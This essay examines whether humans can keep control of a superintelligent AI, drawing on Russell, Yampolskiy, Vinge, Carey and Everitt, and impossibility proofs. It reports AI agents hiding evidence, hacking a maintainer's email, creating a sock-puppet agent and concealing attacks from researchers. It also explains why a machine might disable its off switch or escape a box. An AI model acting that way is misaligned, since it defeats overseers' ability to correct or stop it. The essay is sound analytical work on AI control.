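# Can Less Intelligent Agents Control More Intelligent Ones? Humans as the Pets, Cattle or Peers of Superintelligent AI

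## What does it mean for a less intelligent agent to control a more intelligent one?

The control problem is the question of how people could direct, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms them at nearly every mental task. Many researchers doubt that people could do it for long. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, warned that once computers got control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from that remark and argues against building such machines at all.

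Animals come up so often in this debate because living alongside them is the richest experience anyone has of very unequal minds coexisting. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes human dominance on Earth to brains rather than muscles or teeth. The AI researcher Stuart Russell speaks of the "gorilla problem", in which gorillas live at people's mercy despite being much stronger. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* contains an objection to this parallel, which is that natural selection produced both gorillas and humans but did not produce AI. Even if the parallel holds, animals under the power of a more intelligent species can live very different lives, as a lapdog, a dairy cow and a gorilla losing its forest do. Telling such cases apart requires some vocabulary.

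### Intelligence and the capability gap

Intelligence in this debate means more than exam marks or quick wit. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviewed a century of psychologists' definitions and found that they share an individual dealing with an environment, a goal at which the individual can succeed or fail, and situations that nobody could wholly anticipate. It summarizes intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a dog or a program. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still ranks the 2007 formula among the closest that researchers have come to a consensus.

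The formula doesn't specify what goals the agent has or how it thinks. A machine could be brilliant at protecting people or at making paperclips, and either would count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter treat reasoning, planning and learning as means to success, and allow that a machine might succeed by means that humans lack. So whether a machine "really understands" anything matters much less here than whether it achieves its goals.

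Breadth matters because narrow skill has proved a poor guide to intelligence. People once considered mental arithmetic a hallmark of intelligence, but it is trivial for a computer. IQ doesn't help either, because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would still work for machines many orders of magnitude more intelligent than those people.

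Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any mind that far outperforms human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". For questions of control, a more useful measure is the capability gap, which is how far one agent exceeds another at achieving its aims across the tasks that matter in a contest between them. A chess program beats every living person at chess, but anyone can switch it off because skill at chess doesn't help it prevent that. The skills that decide who can switch off whom include persuasion, planning, deception and breaking into computers. The gap doesn't settle the contest alone, because one side may start with more access, money or weapons.

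### Influence, ownership and good results

Control is the power to set, correct or stop what another agent does, even when that agent would prefer otherwise. Without that last condition, control is easy to confuse with several weaker things.

A cat that yowls at five in the morning influences its owner and usually gets breakfast, but it doesn't control the owner, who can still shut the bedroom door. The political philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes influence from control in the same way for citizens and governments. In *Democratic control* (2013), he argues that people control a state only if their influence pushes it in a direction they find acceptable and is "unconditioned", meaning that it doesn't depend on the stronger party putting up with it.

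Owning an agent is a legal claim, which is different from controlling it. The Technium, a blog on technology, describes a proposal by the researcher Kate Darling to treat AIs and robots under the laws and customs that already apply to pets and working animals. Such rules can settle who pays when a dog bites someone, but they don't physically restrain the dog. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes an older warning about armed forces that own much of the world's computing power and put an ultra-intelligent machine to work: "the servant can become the master".

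The most important distinction is between controlling an agent and getting a good result from it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) illustrate the difference with a chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping a person talking. Some users like the conversation, and some would be better off without it. Suppose the bot manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what they really want, works out what they do want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. Every user gets the right outcome, but none of them controls the bot. Carey and Everitt test for control by asking whether the system would still obey if the person changed their mind. If the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative bot scores −1 on the scale of the user's interests, where 0 is the value of having it switched off.

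They then state what real control over an off switch requires. The system must be obedient:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Here H = 0 means that the human requests a shutdown, S = 0 means that the system and any helpers it has created shut down, and "do" means that the request is set by an outside intervention, regardless of what the system did beforehand to prevent it. The system must also leave the human vigilant, meaning that the human requests a shutdown whenever their information makes it the better choice in expectation. Finally, the system must be cautious, meaning that switching it off is never harmful in expectation. Without that condition, a system could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions does the human no net harm in expectation. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to passing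 the change-of-mind test for every change of mind that leaves the human as vigilant as before.

None of these conditions requires the human to be more intelligent than the machine, so the idea of a less intelligent agent controlling a more intelligent one isn't a contradiction. A capability gap first threatens vigilance, since a person who can't follow what a machine is doing can't tell when to stop it. Carey and Everitt point out that a person who always asks for shutdown is still perfectly vigilant, but this is a crude remedy because it makes the machine useless. Their definition is also limited to a single yes-or-no instruction. They concede that a system could satisfy it while curing cancer and manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

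Economists know a milder form of this as the principal–agent problem. The principal assigns a task, and the agent carries it out and often knows more about it. (This is a narrower use of "agent" than Legg and Hutter's.) *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, separates the familiar problem, in which a sponsor wants an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes, from a newer one between the developer and the AI. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, adds that the newer problem becomes serious when the machine's interests differ from those of the person who switched it on, it has more power than that person, and it wants more resources than are held by people no more powerful than that person.

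### "Please stop the car!"

Control also comes in degrees, depending on how much the system decides for itself. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguishes four types and illustrates them with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does | What remains for the passenger to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | Whether, when and where to stop |
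| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder | Whether to stop |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and pulls in at the next rest stop | What the trip is for |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at the gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout | Nothing |

In the delegated case, the car may well be right about the workout, but it still makes the decision, and Yampolskiy says that the AI is in control. He argues that there is a trade-off between safety and control across the whole list. A car that obeys literally can kill its passenger by following a foolish order, while a car that overrules foolish orders has taken control from the passenger. *The Uncontrollability of AI*, his short version of the paper for Daily Philosophy, concludes that humanity can "either be protected or respected, but not both".

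That is too stark, I would say if the car were the only evidence.

The change-of-mind test shows why, because it checks whether a correction holds. A passenger who ends up at the rest stop and says "no, I meant right here, I'm going to be sick" still has control if the car then pulls over, even if it had been guessing what the passenger wanted. If it drives on to the restroom, control has become the delegated type, though nobody decided that it should. People often let pilots and surgeons make decisions while keeping the power to dismiss them. Yampolskiy's standard is also demanding because he requires both control and complete safety, and a person who has the power to stop a machine can use that power badly.

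### Restraining a system or shaping what it wants

Proposals for keeping control fall into two families. Capability control limits what a system is able to do. *Superintelligence 13* lists the main methods:

- Boxing cuts the system's contact with the outside world to a minimum, though a system with no contact at all is of no use to anyone.
- Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays.
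- Stunting holds down its abilities or its information. A strong system may infer a great deal from very little, so it is hard to stunt one enough to be safe and still have something worth running.
- Tripwires test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a line.

Motivational control shapes the goals a system's behaviour pursues, so that the system does not need to be restrained. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence, which is why people place so much hope in motivational control.

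Motivational control, however, covers two different aims. Designers might build a machine that wants to do what people tell it, so that people keep making the decisions, or one that wants people to flourish, which may make decisions for them, like the car at the gym. Yampolskiy complains that essentially all recent work on friendly AI is about putting machines in charge without hurting anyone. Carey and Everitt's work on obedience shows that this is an overstatement, but the two aims do get confused, and achieving the second would not be human control in the sense defined above.

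### Pets, cattle, peers or none of these

Three questions sort the possible outcomes.

1. **Can the system override humans?** If it can't, and humans can override it, the outcome is human control. If neither side can simply override the other and they deal with each other as equals, it is the peer outcome.
2. **If it can, does it value humans for their own sake?** If so, it looks after them, and this is the pet outcome.
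3. **If it doesn't, does it need them?** A system that keeps humans because they are useful to it gives the cattle outcome. One that neither values nor needs them gives displacement: humans lose land, resources or their lives to its other aims. Killing them need not be the point, any more than a developer clearing a forest has something against gorillas.

Pets and cattle can both be treated well. A farmer keeps the herd healthy and well fed because sick cows give less milk. The difference shows when care is no longer profitable, because a pet's owner will usually still provide it.

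These labels are comparisons, and people's real relations with animals are less clear-cut. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, observe that people treat pets as something like persons and livestock as tools, and can care affectionately for the same animal they use for practical ends. Their proposed "Shepherd Test" scores a powerful agent from 0 to 1 on how far it controls weaker agents, how much care it gives them without direct benefit to itself, how far it uses them for its own goals, and how highly it ranks its own survival. The first three scores closely match the three questions. Since each is a matter of degree, a system could score high on both care and use, which would place it between a pet owner and a farmer, or it could value some people and only use others.

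Writers also use the names loosely. In Darling's proposal, the AIs are the pets and working animals, and humans are the owners. Sparrow uses "pet" more broadly, for people living under any friendly AI that could override them if it wished, however it behaves. This broader use matters when a machine could overrule everybody but wishes only to obey. People control this machine by Carey and Everitt's test, because it would still obey them if they changed their minds. Sparrow would count them as its pets, because only the machine's own wishes keep it from overriding them.

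## Why think the less intelligent cannot stay in control?

Control doesn't by definition require the controller to be the more intelligent party, so anyone who expects people to lose control of a superintelligence owes an argument. The usual one runs like this:

1. An agent with aims of its own will sometimes achieve them better by not obeying.
2. An agent much more capable than its controller can find ways of not obeying that the controller cannot foresee.
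3. The controller has to succeed every time, for as long as the agent exists.
4. So control eventually fails.

Most authors emphasize one of the premises and take the others for granted. The worry is older than computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that banned machines after a civil war between their supporters and opponents. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned the novel in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), one of two talks he gave on BBC radio that year. He predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. His other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), mentions the possibility of keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought people would feel greatly humbled even if this worked.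 Russell (2019) quotes from both talks in *Human Compatible*. Later writers who make the argument mostly try to show why turning off the power wouldn't work.

### Does disobeying pay?

Russell imagines a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will predict that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Russell puts it, so disabling its off switch becomes a step toward its goal. It doesn't need a survival instinct or a dislike of people to do this. Russell expects capable machines to pursue money and computing power too, because these help with almost any goal.

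Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, argued that machines would have no drive to preserve themselves unless people built one in. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, answers that the drive would appear anyway, because a machine has to keep running to achieve whatever goal people did build in. He also doesn't expect greater intelligence to change that goal, just as a self-driving car that gets better at driving won't start refusing to go to house numbers divisible by 17.

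How strong is the temptation? Suppose p is the chance that somebody will press the switch, V is how much the machine values finishing its task, and c is what disabling the switch would cost it. Disabling the switch pays when

pV > c

c is high for a clumsy robot, because it would probably break something or alert its owner while trying to disable the switch. c falls as robots become more capable, so a robot that obeys at one level of ability may stop obeying at the next even if its goals stay the same. But c also includes whatever value the robot places on obedience. If its designers can make that value large enough, the robot will never gain by disabling the switch, however easy that is to do.

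Russell accepts that whether people stay in control can depend on how the machines are designed. He blames the coffee problem on what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective. In the last part of his book, he proposes an alternative that he hopes will keep machines beneficial forever.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, compared intelligent machines to slaves in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help but also subservient, and Wiener argued that nobody can have both completely. He supposed that in ancient times a clever Greek philosopher must often have dominated the less intelligent Roman who owned him. Wiener names no such philosopher, and the comparison assumes what it needs to show, because a Greek captive arrived with aims that his owner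 had no part in forming, whereas a machine gets its aims from the people who build and train it.

His better argument is that people are bad at saying what they want. He describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. He also retells W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. A machine with a slightly wrong goal can be hard to control without being rebellious, because its goal will sometimes conflict with its owner's wishes, and an order to stop would then keep it from achieving that goal.

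Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects some of these misunderstandings to disappear as machines improve. In an interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagined asking an AI to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Hinton still expects a much smarter system to take control a lot of the time, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

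Some evidence now comes from real systems. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a case described by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in its way, the agent hid the evidence, hacked the maintainer's email and set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Ma, their task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and they conspired to hide their actions from the researchers.

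The Hugging Face agents were working on a hacking task, so the attack provides little evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary work would behave like this. But the premise is only that disobeying sometimes benefits an agent, and it evidently does for existing systems.

### Can the controller foresee the escape?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and objects that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

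Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asks readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that, after some years of thought, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. The prisoner only has to be faster than the masters, not cleverer. Vinge called this the weak form of superhuman intelligence. In the strong form the mind is also better, and he doubted that even a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight.

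Wiener had already explained why speed alone threatens control. To stop a machine in time, people need both the power to act and the information to know when. He compares people who lack that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may work well but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. An off switch doesn't help people who learn too late that they should have pressed it, and this is where Carey and Everitt's condition of vigilance fails.

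Wiener's evidence was a checkers program. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, sometimes with tactics he hadn't foreseen. Russell makes the same point with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go. He writes that people can't "just switch off" a superintelligence, any more than they can beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

Board games are an imperfect analogy, though, because the players start with equal forces, while a jailer starts with the walls, the keys and the power supply. A controller can also stop an escape without foreseeing it, just as a bank vault keeps out burglars whose plans nobody guessed. So the argument needs a stronger premise, that at least one of the unforeseen ways of disobeying would also get past defences that don't depend on predicting the plan.

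How likely that is depends on how many moves the agent has. In tic-tac-toe a player can consider every possibility, and Yampolskiy agrees that people can fully control a program that plays only that game. Wiener points out that war and business have no such complete theory. Vinge's prisoner is between these cases. It has only a data link, so it can't get out unless its masters act on its advice. But they want its advice, and every useful answer gives it another move.

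Experience in 2026 partly supports the strengthened premise. In September OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, and Ma notes that some happened after the company added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack. Its engineers knew what they were guarding against, and the agents were much weaker than those Vinge had in mind. However, people did find out about these hacks.

Hinton made a more everyday comparison at a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Field quotes him as saying that asking people to supervise a much more intelligent system is like asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. The comparison is persuasive partly because the adult has advantages besides intelligence, such as strength, money and the ability to drive. The child would be in a much better position if the adult were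 behind bars and the child had the key. The adult would then have to persuade the child to unlock the door, though most adults could probably do that quickly.

Hinton added that there are "not many examples in nature" of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones. The exception he often gives is a baby controlling its mother, and that control depends on the mother caring about the baby.

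Vinge also considered building rules of conduct into the machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than a machine without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. People would then give up control to keep up with one another, rather than lose it in a contest with the machine. This could happen even if they could foresee every escape. But people can also coordinate. By September 2026, OpenAI and SpaceX had backed a call from their rival Anthropic to slow the development of the most advanced models. Backing a call is easier than slowing down, so this is only weak evidence against Vinge's prediction.

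### Does every failure count?

Yampolskiy most stresses that control over a superintelligence that keeps improving itself would have to succeed permanently. He argues that people may get several attempts at easier control problems but only one at this, and that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Russell agrees that systems with a global impact allow no do-overs. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, quotes Hinton as saying in October, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

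The premise is false if taken literally, since OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July 2026 and people are still in charge. The controller has to prevent every irreversible failure, which is easier than preventing every failure. It becomes easier still if recoverable failures come first, because people can learn from them. But the machine may learn too. Wiener noted that tricks that had beaten the checkers program could stop working after it studied its earlier games.

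The other demanding part is "for as long as the agent exists". One of the definitions Yampolskiy collects describes the control problem as how people could keep sufficient control "indefinitely". Over an unlimited time, a small yearly risk of irreversible failure adds up to near certainty unless it shrinks fast enough from year to year, and none of the premises rules that out.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing. This doesn't really answer Huang, who disputes where the 10% comes from. But the need for control to succeed permanently doesn't depend on that number. If a failure can happen only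 once, there won't be earlier cases from which to calculate its probability.

### Which premise carries the most weight?

Yampolskiy concludes that people can't fully control advanced AI, and complains that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable even in principle. He also quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the problem, against declaring it impossible too quickly. Such a declaration covers every possible design for a mind, Yudkowsky points out, and a single counterexample would refute it. (Whether mathematics can settle the matter is a separate question.)

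The argument depends most on its first premise, that disobeying will sometimes serve the agent's aims, so that is the best place to look for a counterexample. If the capability gap is large enough, the more capable agent can almost by definition find ways around the other, and it is hard to deny that people must avoid failures they can't undo. But these claims matter only if the machine has something to gain from disobeying. Vinge's prisoner could think for a million years without planning an escape if it had no wish to leave. Vinge himself imagined such a machine, a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, and called the dream wonderful.

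People would still have to check that the machine has no reason to disobey. A machine that does have a reason may be able to hide it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already hiding things from researchers. Designers therefore need to get the machine's aims right and confirm that they have, and confirming this becomes harder as the capability gap grows.

### The gorilla problem

Many people find a comparison with animals more convincing than any list of premises. Russell writes that around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the human lineage, which now has power over gorillas. His gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. He assumes that humans control other species because humans are more intelligent.

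Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objects that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, "smarter than chimpanzees" has no meaning either, but that doesn't protect chimpanzees from people.

Russell has the stronger argument in that exchange, but it doesn't establish which human advantage put humans in control. A person alone in a forest without tools doesn't control a gorilla, let alone a tiger. People control tigers with rifles, fences and tranquillizer darts, and few of the people who use them could have invented them.

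Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but hadn't started school. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution they had seen, understand a gesture showing where a reward was, or work out what somebody was trying to do.

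On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% of the trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and both ape species between 33% and 36%. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick and adding quantities.

If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the children's special skill was learning from and communicating with other people, a skill that later lets them absorb what their whole group knows. They think a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills.

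Adult humans may still be better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning. The study compared chimpanzees aged ten on average with children aged two and a half, who hadn't started school and whose brains were still maturing. The apes also had to interpret the gestures of another species, which the children didn't. The original result is probably not a fluke, since *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* mentions that bonobos also fall behind children on the social tasks. But the tests may not be sensitive enough to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys did about as well as the apes.

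### What culture adds

Better evidence comes from knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues that a population of individuals with fairly weak intelligence can, over many generations, produce things far more sophisticated than any genius could invent alone. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork went through a series of worse versions first.

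The article's best example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but cyanide can do serious harm over the years even in amounts too small to taste. A clever cook who skipped half the steps would taste nothing wrong and might well decide that the tradition was a waste of time. In this case, people are safer following the tradition than relying on their own judgment.

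*Pathways to cultural adaptation* credits this kind of accumulated knowledge with letting humans settle everywhere from deserts to the frozen north. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace it to the way of life of hunter-gatherers, who cooperated with unrelated people, divided up the work and moved often between camps. This let skills spread and combine.

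Individual ability still matters, since gorillas would gain little from access to written human knowledge. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* argues that learning from others takes hold only when individuals know enough for their behaviour to be worth copying. It also cites observations that culture starts to accumulate only above certain thresholds of individual problem-solving ability.

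So Russell is about half right about why humans control other species. Individual intelligence let humans accumulate knowledge, and that knowledge and large-scale cooperation gave them control. This seems at first to favor people, because a single machine more intelligent than any human would face billions of people with armies, laboratories and thousands of years of shared knowledge. Its intelligence alone might not give it the kind of control that humans have over gorillas.

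### Do AI systems have the same advantage?

Language models already have much of the knowledge that people spend decades acquiring, because they learn from an enormous body of human writing. They can also pass on what they learn more faithfully than any teacher, since an exact copy of a model has all the skills of the original. Making that copy takes about as long as copying any large file, far less than the years it takes to train another surgeon.

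Turing anticipated this in 1951. When he predicted that machines would take control, he said that they wouldn't die and that they could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits". Both would help them accumulate and share knowledge. His version of the argument doesn't rest on the intelligence of one machine, so it holds up better than Russell's against the evidence about apes and toddlers.

AI systems have also started to cooperate. Constantin quotes an October *Guardian* interview in which Hinton said that people used to dismiss the idea of rogue agents communicating with one another, but that this has since happened. The *Guardian* presented his remarks alongside the Hugging Face attack.

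Some of the advantage humans gain from cooperating may not carry over to copies of an AI model. The hunter-gatherers Migliano and Vinicius describe benefited from specializing in different tasks and exchanging what they knew. A million copies of one model start with the same blind spots, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. Copies also have no reason to unite against people unless doing so serves an aim they share, which again depends on whether they would gain by disobeying.

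Much of what people have accumulated is also physical. An AI can absorb everything ever written about power stations without having one. Owning such things gives people an advantage only as long as they can run them themselves, and Russell describes how airlines have been giving up that ability. Computers first helped to draw up flight schedules, then took over assigning crews, booking seats and planning maintenance, and are now taking over the job of rerouting planes and passengers when something goes wrong. On April 3, 2018, a single computer fault delayed or cancelled about 15,000 flights in Europe because the airlines, which still had their planes, couldn't run their timetables without the computer.

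## Has it been proved that a superintelligence cannot be controlled?

No one has proved that a superintelligence cannot be controlled. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can check every possible program for harm, but that limit applies to simple programs as much as to intelligent ones, and nobody has to run a program they can't check. Other arguments rely on a paradox, the theory of regulation or the definition of superintelligence, and each needs an extra assumption that a defender of human control can reasonably reject.

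### The halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) claims that total containment is impossible in principle. Its proof builds on a 1936 result by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who independently showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever.

To see why, suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. The program runs forever if it is predicted to stop, and stops if it is predicted to run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so the procedure can't be right about every program.

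Alfonseca and colleagues extend this from stopping to harm:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm checker. Given any program R and input D, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then runs a routine that harms people.
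4. HaltHarm harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the second step.
5. So the checker's verdict on HaltHarm reveals whether T stops. This would work for every T, which Turing and Church proved impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

In symbols:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They call the machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". No algorithm can make that prediction in every case, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

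### What does the theorem rule out?

The proof doesn't depend on a capability gap. HaltHarm is a two-step program that needs no intelligence, and a superintelligence couldn't build the perfect checker either, even for programs far less intelligent than itself. The theorem also covers people, since a person who strictly follows instructions with pencil and paper can carry out any program. Alfonseca seems to accept this. Yuan (2021) reports that he thinks full control of human-level AI would also be impossible, and that he asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can, but prisons still hold most of their prisoners without perfect control.

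The theorem also concerns all programs at once, while people usually want to know about one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, traces the core of the argument to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. But a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved that an operating system does what its designers intended.

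One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. A busy beaver is a program that writes as many symbols as a program of its size can before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and the methods needed become more complex without limit as the programs grow. At the time of their paper, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024.

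Their definition of containment also has two parts. The controller must stop harmful programs and allow harmless ones, and the impossibility result depends on requiring both. A checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless would never approve a harmful one, and the theorem does not rule out building it. It would have to refuse some harmless programs, so the practical question is how many useful ones people would lose.

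People can also control a program without predicting everything it might do. HaltHarm is hard to judge only because T might run forever. If an operator stops every program after an hour, HaltHarm can do harm only if T finishes within that hour, which the operator can check by running T in isolation for an hour. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, but show that designers can build infinitely many provably aligned systems from a few proven parts.

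In one of their designs, a second program judges each output before release and replaces any bad one with a harmless one. They admit that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want. The guarantee can also fail when a language model runs in a loop as an agent, because the judge assesses each output separately and not their combined effect.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such proofs work only for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or climate change couldn't be so restricted. CSER answers that even an AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face wouldn't need to run arbitrary programs. CSER's argument is stronger, but it concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

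The claim has also become more modest. The 2016 version of the paper called containment impossible, while the 2021 version says this of total containment and allows that an imperfect checker might get its error rate as close to zero as anyone likes.

Yampolskiy agrees that, in theory, designers don't have to deal with an arbitrary AI, but he expects them to end up with one. He estimates that about 1% of researchers are safety-minded, because a top machine-learning conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. He calculates that even if these researchers are ten times as productive as the rest, they have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI.

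Workshop attendance is a poor measure of how a laboratory will design its systems, and a carelessly built program is still one particular program. But the worry behind the arithmetic is serious. Russell writes that a machine treated as a black box "might as well have arrived from outer space". Developers train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, so they can easily produce a system they don't know how to check. This problem comes from how people build AI, and they could in principle build it differently.

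### Imperfect checks and changing machines

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents a proof that verifying safety is "coNP-complete" even if a few errors are tolerated. In problems of this kind, a single bad case is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but confirming that there are no bad cases can take impossibly long in the worst case, assuming that no fast algorithm exists for these problems, as most computer scientists believe. The paper also calls a "safety-critical AI system", in the traditional engineering sense, a logical impossibility. That conclusion is far too strong, because checking that two circuit designs always give the same output is equally hard in the worst case, and chip makers do it routinely.

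The most ambitious recent attempt at a proof concerns machines that rewrite themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that people can in principle check a fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though the search may be hopelessly long, as it would be for the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions in chess. He then considers an update rule that turns each program into its successor and makes some safe programs unsafe. He proves that, under certain technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether an update will preserve the program's safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe.

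He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety. He thinks adding a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit everything a general AI might do would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

The conclusion about certificates doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose a program is safe if it always gives an answer, and each update adds 1 to all of a program's answers, unless its answer to the first question is 0, in which case it freezes permanently. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, so his theorem applies and no checker works for every program. But a program that answers 1 to every question will answer 2 after the first update, then 3, then 4. Although it never stops changing, it is easy to prove that it will never freeze, because its answers are never 0.

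The theorem doesn't depend on intelligence, so it doesn't matter that a counting program isn't a general intelligence. A self-improving AI could likewise install only changes that somebody had proved safe, though it would miss some improvements. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

### "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy also offers a proof about control itself. In it, an AI that carries out every order literally is told to "Disobey!" He argues that the AI violates this order whether it obeys or disobeys, so it is out of control. His inspirations are the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and Gödel's work on statements that mathematics can't prove.

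The paradox shows that no agent can follow every conceivable order. But it applies equally to an army recruit, so it doesn't depend on the agent being more intelligent than the person in charge. That person also loses nothing, because nothing they could want depends on the order. Yampolskiy distinguishes it from an order that an agent merely can't fulfil, such as to draw a four-sided triangle, but the difference hardly matters for control because neither order can be followed. An agent can follow the most important order, "Stop!", without any paradox.

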